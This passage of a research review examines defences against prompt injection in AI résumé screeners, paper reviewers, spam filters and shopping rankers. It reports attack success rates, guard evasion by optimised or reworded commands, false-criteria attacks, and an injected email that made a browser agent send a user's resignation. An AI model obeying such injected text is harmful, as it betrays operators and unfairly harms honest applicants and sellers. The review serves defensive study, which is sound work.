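The counterfeit campaigns also needed networks of hacked sites, which defenders could make harder to keep, whereas an injected sentence takes almost no money or effort and may work from a single document. Search engines could stop using a part of the page that spammers abused, as Google did with the keywords meta tag, and still rank the page by its other text and links. But a model that grades an essay has to read the essay, and any sentence in it may contain the command.

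The first view seems more accurate for web search and large shops, where operators can demote items before the model reads them and have years of data about their authors. It is much less reassuring about models that mark exams, review papers or screen résumés for a small company. These models often receive an item directly from its author, with little other information, so more depends on whether they can ignore a command in the text they are judging.

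## Tests of defences for language-model rankers, filters and graders

The operator of a ranker, filter or grader controls what happens before and after the model reads an item. The operator can clean the file, have another program inspect it, mark its text as untrusted, train the model to ignore commands in the text, or compare the verdict with other evidence. Researchers have tested all of these defences to some extent, though the largest AI companies have mostly published work on agents.

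### Reading only what a person would see

Operators can first defend against injected text when software converts a file into text. They can turn each page into an image and extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR), so that off-page or invisible text never reaches the model. Or they can keep the normal conversion and check its output against the image.

In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) built a tool that finds hidden commands by comparing a document's text with what appears on the page. It first looks for passages that resemble ten typical injected phrases, then runs OCR on the small part of the page where each suspicious passage should appear. Any words missing from the image are hidden. The comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid them. The tool found the hidden command in all 26 test documents, which covered nine methods of hiding text.

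PhantomLint raised three alarms, all false, on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them by then or the tool missed them. In a separate collection, the tool found the hidden commands in all 113 real documents that contained them and raised no alarm about six documents with visible commands. This collection favoured the tool, because Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for well-known injected phrases, some of which are also on the tool's list. A hidden command with unusual wording might not trigger the tool's first step.

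The tool took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, or roughly 62 hours for the whole conference. That is fast enough for a conference but too slow for a web search engine.

PhantomLint's first step would normally ignore a hidden list of skills, because the list isn't a command. About nine in ten of the injected résumés at hireEZ were of this kind. An employer could catch these too by comparing every passage with the page image, or could give the model only the OCR text. The second option loses some accuracy, because OCR misreads words. OCR can also read nearly white text that a person would miss, so Murray had to blur low-contrast areas first.

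In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) measured how much evidence of injection is lost when software converts a PDF to plain text. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and hid commands in a third of them. Meta's Prompt Guard, which received only the extracted text, found 25% of the injections in the test set. A detector that also used the size, colour and position of the text found 971 of 973, but wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files. The reported accuracy on matched pairs implies that nearly all of these false alarms were control files matched to the injected ones, and that the detector flagged about 8% of those controls.

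All the files came from one generator, which makes detection easier. A simple model that only counted words got a perfect score, partly by learning phrases and markers the generator left behind. The main detector also had trouble with methods it had not been trained on. When trained without acrostics, it scored the injected file above its harmless match in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

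### How guards inspect the text

*PISmith* (2026) describes how several guards work. Prompt Guard is a small language model that Meta trained to classify text as injected or harmless. DataSentinel is a detector trained against injected text that was repeatedly altered to escape detection. PromptArmor needs no special training. It uses an ordinary language model to find injected passages, deletes the matching text and passes on the rest of the item.

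According to *PromptArmor* (2025), current models are well suited to detecting injected prompts because they can compare a passage with the operator's task. For example, a request for a recommendation might be normal in an email but out of place in a scientific paper.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared eight defences for graders. They tested whether attacks could raise the scores of deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, programming and mathematics. Re-tokenization, which splits words into unusual pieces to disrupt an attacker's carefully chosen text, blocked the most attacks but made the grader much worse at its normal work. A language model prompted to detect injections gave a better balance of protection and normal grading than re-tokenization, with one extra model call per answer.

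Guards that need less computation let more attacks through. Maloyan and Namiot tested a filter for known phrases, a trained classifier and a check for text that a language model scores as unusually predictable or unpredictable. A plain command got past each guard 32% to 45% of the time, and past all three together 18.5% of the time. If the guards' mistakes had been independent, a command would have got past all three about 6% of the time, so the guards tended to miss the same texts. Commands improved by a search program got past all three 42% of the time. The researchers didn't report false alarms, so the guards may also have blocked many honest answers.

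David C warns against relying on lists of banned phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Persuasion is even harder to detect, and Prompt Guard missed nearly all the persuasive product listings in the shopping tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that well-developed attacks on agents usually get past input classifiers, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

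Gharami and colleagues propose a system that also tests the model's behaviour. It rewords the input slightly several times and checks whether the review changes, on the theory that small changes in wording disrupt injected commands. The system rejects a paper if any of three tests flags it: this one, a comparison with OCR, or a classifier. Combining the tests this way catches more injections but also wrongly rejects more honest papers. If each test wrongly flagged 2% of honest papers, independently of the others, the system would reject almost 6% of them. The experiment used 20 papers, too few to measure an error rate of that size.

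### When most alarms are false

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés and 1% contain injected text, roughly the rate at hireEZ. A guard that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 5% of clean résumés would raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right. For half to be right, the guard could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of clean résumés.

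The table applies the published error rates of two detectors to the same 10,000 résumés.

| Detector | Injections caught | Clean items flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example guard | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector | 99.8% | 4.0% | 100 | 397 | 20% |
| PhantomLint | 100% | 0.09% | 100 | 9 | 92% |

PhantomLint misses almost no commands, but its alarms on résumés would be hardly more trustworthy than the example guard's, because nearly all résumés are clean. At hireEZ, about 7 of every 10,000 résumés contained commands. If PhantomLint's error rate on conference papers also held for résumés, it would raise about seven true alarms and nine false ones per 10,000 résumés. Even these figures are too optimistic for résumés, since PhantomLint looks only for commands.

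The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. If software rejects every flagged résumé, 495 honest applicants lose their chance at the job and may never learn why. The same person could be flagged repeatedly, because a résumé template that sets off a detector at one employer will set it off at every employer that uses the same detector. A seller on a large marketplace at least sees that a listing has disappeared and may be able to appeal, but loses sales in the meantime.

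An employer could instead have someone read the flagged résumés. At two minutes each, the example guard's 585 alarms would take about 20 hours. Deleting the hidden text and judging what remains would take less work. It would remove a dishonest applicant's advantage with almost no harm to honest applicants. Deleting visible text is riskier, because a security engineer's résumé may mention prompt injection for good reason, and Murray's paper prints several injected commands as examples.

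Defences inside the model can also produce false alarms by making its verdicts stricter. If the trained defence that Mu and colleagues tested performed the same way on these 10,000 résumés, it would stop about 15 injections and reject about 1,000 honest applicants whom the undefended model would have accepted. An employer would need a strong reason to use it, even if the undefended model was too generous to some of those applicants.

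### Marking untrusted text

The operator can also change the prompt, at almost no cost. Tags or other delimiters can show the model where an item begins and ends, and David C notes that marking data this way can make injection harder. The operator can also warn the model to ignore any commands inside the item, or use a "sandwich" prompt, which repeats the task after the item.

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, tested warnings and sandwich prompts on filters for spam, toxic comments and negative reviews. The injected text either gave the model a command or gave it false criteria for its decision without telling it which verdict to reach. The table shows the percentage of Gemma-3-27B's correct verdicts that each kind of text reversed.

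| Injected text | Filter | No defence | Warning | Task repeated after the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short command | Toxic comments | 98.7 | 4.7 | 97.7 |
| Short command | Spam | 100.0 | 21.8 | 90.4 |
| False criteria | Toxic comments | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| False criteria | Spam | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

The warning worked well against the short command, but repeating the task barely helped. The reranker in the shopping pipeline also had instructions before and after the listings, and it still followed some injected commands. Neither the warning nor the repetition had any effect on false criteria. The false criteria did better than the command, but the attackers also put more effort into them, because another model tailored them to each item while the command was the same every time.

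A warning is unreliable even against commands. A slightly longer command reversed 68% of Gemma's spam verdicts despite the warning. On the much smaller Qwen3-4B, a command of about 400 tokens worked every time, regardless of the prompt's wording.

The choice of template can greatly affect a grader's robustness, so Li and colleagues also searched for a better one. Their optimised template resisted several attacks better than existing templates did. An operator could run a similar search, but should include honest items in the test to avoid selecting a template that gives every item a low score.

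### Training models to ignore commands

Developers already train chat models to prioritize the operator's messages. Two research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, add training against injected commands. StruQ uses reserved tokens to separate instructions from data, and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign shows the model two replies to the same injected prompt, one that does the operator's task and one that obeys the injected command, and trains it to prefer the first.

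Liu and colleagues tested both methods on the same three filters. The table again shows the percentage of correct verdicts that each kind of text reversed.

| Filter | Training | Short command | Long command | False criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | StruQ | 14.2 | 12.3 | 47.3 |
| Toxic comments | SecAlign | 9.1 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| Negative reviews | StruQ | 9.5 | 7.2 | 56.1 |
| Negative reviews | SecAlign | 3.3 | 3.4 | 22.8 |
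| Spam | StruQ | 37.9 | 39.6 | 58.9 |
| Spam | SecAlign | 19.0 | 84.8 | 55.3 |

The researchers conclude that this kind of training stops commands but not false criteria. Most of the table fits that conclusion, but the long command still reversed 85% of spam verdicts under SecAlign. SecAlign also did much better than StruQ against false criteria on two of the three filters, although its designers had aimed it at commands.

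Liu and colleagues found that both injected commands and false criteria reduced the model's attention to the operator's instruction, compared with clean items. This drop could be a warning sign, but an operator can measure it only with access to the model's internals, and the study doesn't report how many injections or honest items it would flag.

Commercial developers continuously train against new attacks. OpenAI trained a language model to invent injections against its Atlas browser agent, try them in a simulator and learn from the results. It then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that worked. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an injected email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Gavish (2026) describes a similar cycle for Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs in *Google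 Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. He says attacks now succeed less often but gives no success rates. Neither company's account covers ranking or grading.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. With a failure rate of 2.87%, a job applicant who has one attempt and never sees the score is unlikely to succeed, but an attacker who can keep trying has a better chance. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, a seller who tested 20 different texts on a shopping assistant would have a 44% chance of finding at least one that works.

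### Committees of graders

An operator can also ask several models to judge the same text and take the majority verdict or median score. This helps only if each model usually resists the attack. If five graders each have an independent 20% chance of being fooled, a majority will be fooled about 6% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, a majority will be fooled about 68% of the time, which is worse than using a single grader. Graders can also share weaknesses, so their mistakes may not be independent. A command that worked on one of the open models in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment worked on another 63% of the time.

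Committees of models with mixed designs resisted the attacks surprisingly well. A plain command succeeded 18.7% of the time against five models and 12.4% against seven. Text improved by a search program succeeded 26.8% of the time against five and 19.3% against seven. The study recommends committees of five to seven models for important decisions.

Voting alone doesn't explain these results. The plain command had fooled the five models individually between 30% and 67% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, it should have fooled a majority of them about 49% of the time, not 18.7%. The rules for combining verdicts may account for some of the difference, because the median can stay the same when several scores change, and the committee needed 60% agreement to reach a decision. The paper also lists only five graders, so it isn't clear which models made up the committee of seven. Committees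 may well help, but these figures need to be replicated.

A committee of models costs several times as much as one model, and it has no obvious advantage against an invented qualification that looks genuine to every member. Disagreement between members can still be a useful reason to send an item to a person.

### Evidence from outside the item

The last check compares the verdict with evidence that the judged text's author didn't write. Suppose a shop scores products out of 100, with up to 40 points for the model's reading of the listing and 60 for sales, returns and delivery records. A poor product might get 10 points for its listing and 15 for its record. An injection that won all 40 listing points would raise its total from 25 to 55, still well below the 75 of a good product with 30 points for its listing and 45 for its record.

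Researchers have rarely tested evidence from outside the judged text separately from other defences. The phishing filters studied by Koide and colleagues became harder to fool when they received a list of brands' real domain names, but the team added two other defences at the same time. Adding sales figures and ratings to the shopping pipeline built by Yin and colleagues would show how much protection this data gives and how much it hurts honest new sellers with no sales history.

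A recruiter who checks a model's ranking by interviewing its top ten candidates will probably notice one who can't do the job, but will never meet a good candidate whom an injection pushed down to eleventh. Reading a random sample of the rejected résumés would help reveal such mistakes.

### Commands and false content

Most of these defences rely on the injected text looking like a command or being hidden. The table shows which kinds of injection each could stop and where researchers have tested it.

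| Defence | Commands | Hidden skills or keywords | Visible false claims | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only the page image | Hidden ones | Yes | No | Papers |
| PhantomLint | Hidden ones with familiar wording | No | No | Papers, résumés, web pages |
| Guards | Partly | Rarely | Only if trained on similar text | Graders, product search, résumés |
| Warnings and delimiters | Partly | No evidence | No effect on false criteria | Filters, graders |
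| StruQ and SecAlign | Mostly | No evidence | Partly, for false criteria | Filters |
| OpenAI's and Google's retraining | Partly | No evidence | No evidence | Agents |
| Committees | Partly | No evidence | No evidence | Graders |
| Outside evidence | Limits the gain | Limits the gain | Limits the gain | Phishing filters, with other defences |

An employer who gives the model only an image of each résumé and trains it to ignore commands would stop most of the injected text that researchers found in real résumés. The same defences would help a shop less, because visible persuasion was among the most effective attacks on shopping assistants.

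Limits on the actions a model may take are of little use for protecting rankers, filters and graders. *SecInfer* (2025) makes the same point about Google's AI Overviews and summaries of customer reviews, where the model takes no outside action that a security policy could block.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and two of the largest AI developers don't expect a complete defence against prompt injection. Writing for the Centre in December 2025, David C advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who explain how they reduce it. In the same month, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish says it isn't a problem that a company solves before moving on. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher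 Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organisation, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

In the more encouraging tests, a detector or training method stopped most or all of the attacks. PhantomLint found every hidden command in its collection, and SecAlign kept the short command's success rate below 10% on two of the three filters. These results are consistent with the official positions, because a defence that stops nearly every known attack can still fail against a new one. Research reviewed by Gharami and colleagues found that published defences have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

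How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. Willison (2025) argues that a measure that works 99% of the time isn't a security fix, since databases would be unsafe if protection against SQL injection were only that good. He is right about an agent with access to someone's bank account, where one successful attack can be a disaster. But a search engine that blocked 99% of injected pages would still be useful, because an occasional bad result does the searcher little harm.

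David C advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. A shop can tolerate occasionally recommending the second-best camping stove. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers who studied hireEZ's résumés, told Kingery that visa applications could face similar attacks. A visa office would find it much harder to justify letting a model decide alone, because a wrong refusal can keep a family apart and a wrong approval may be hard to reverse.
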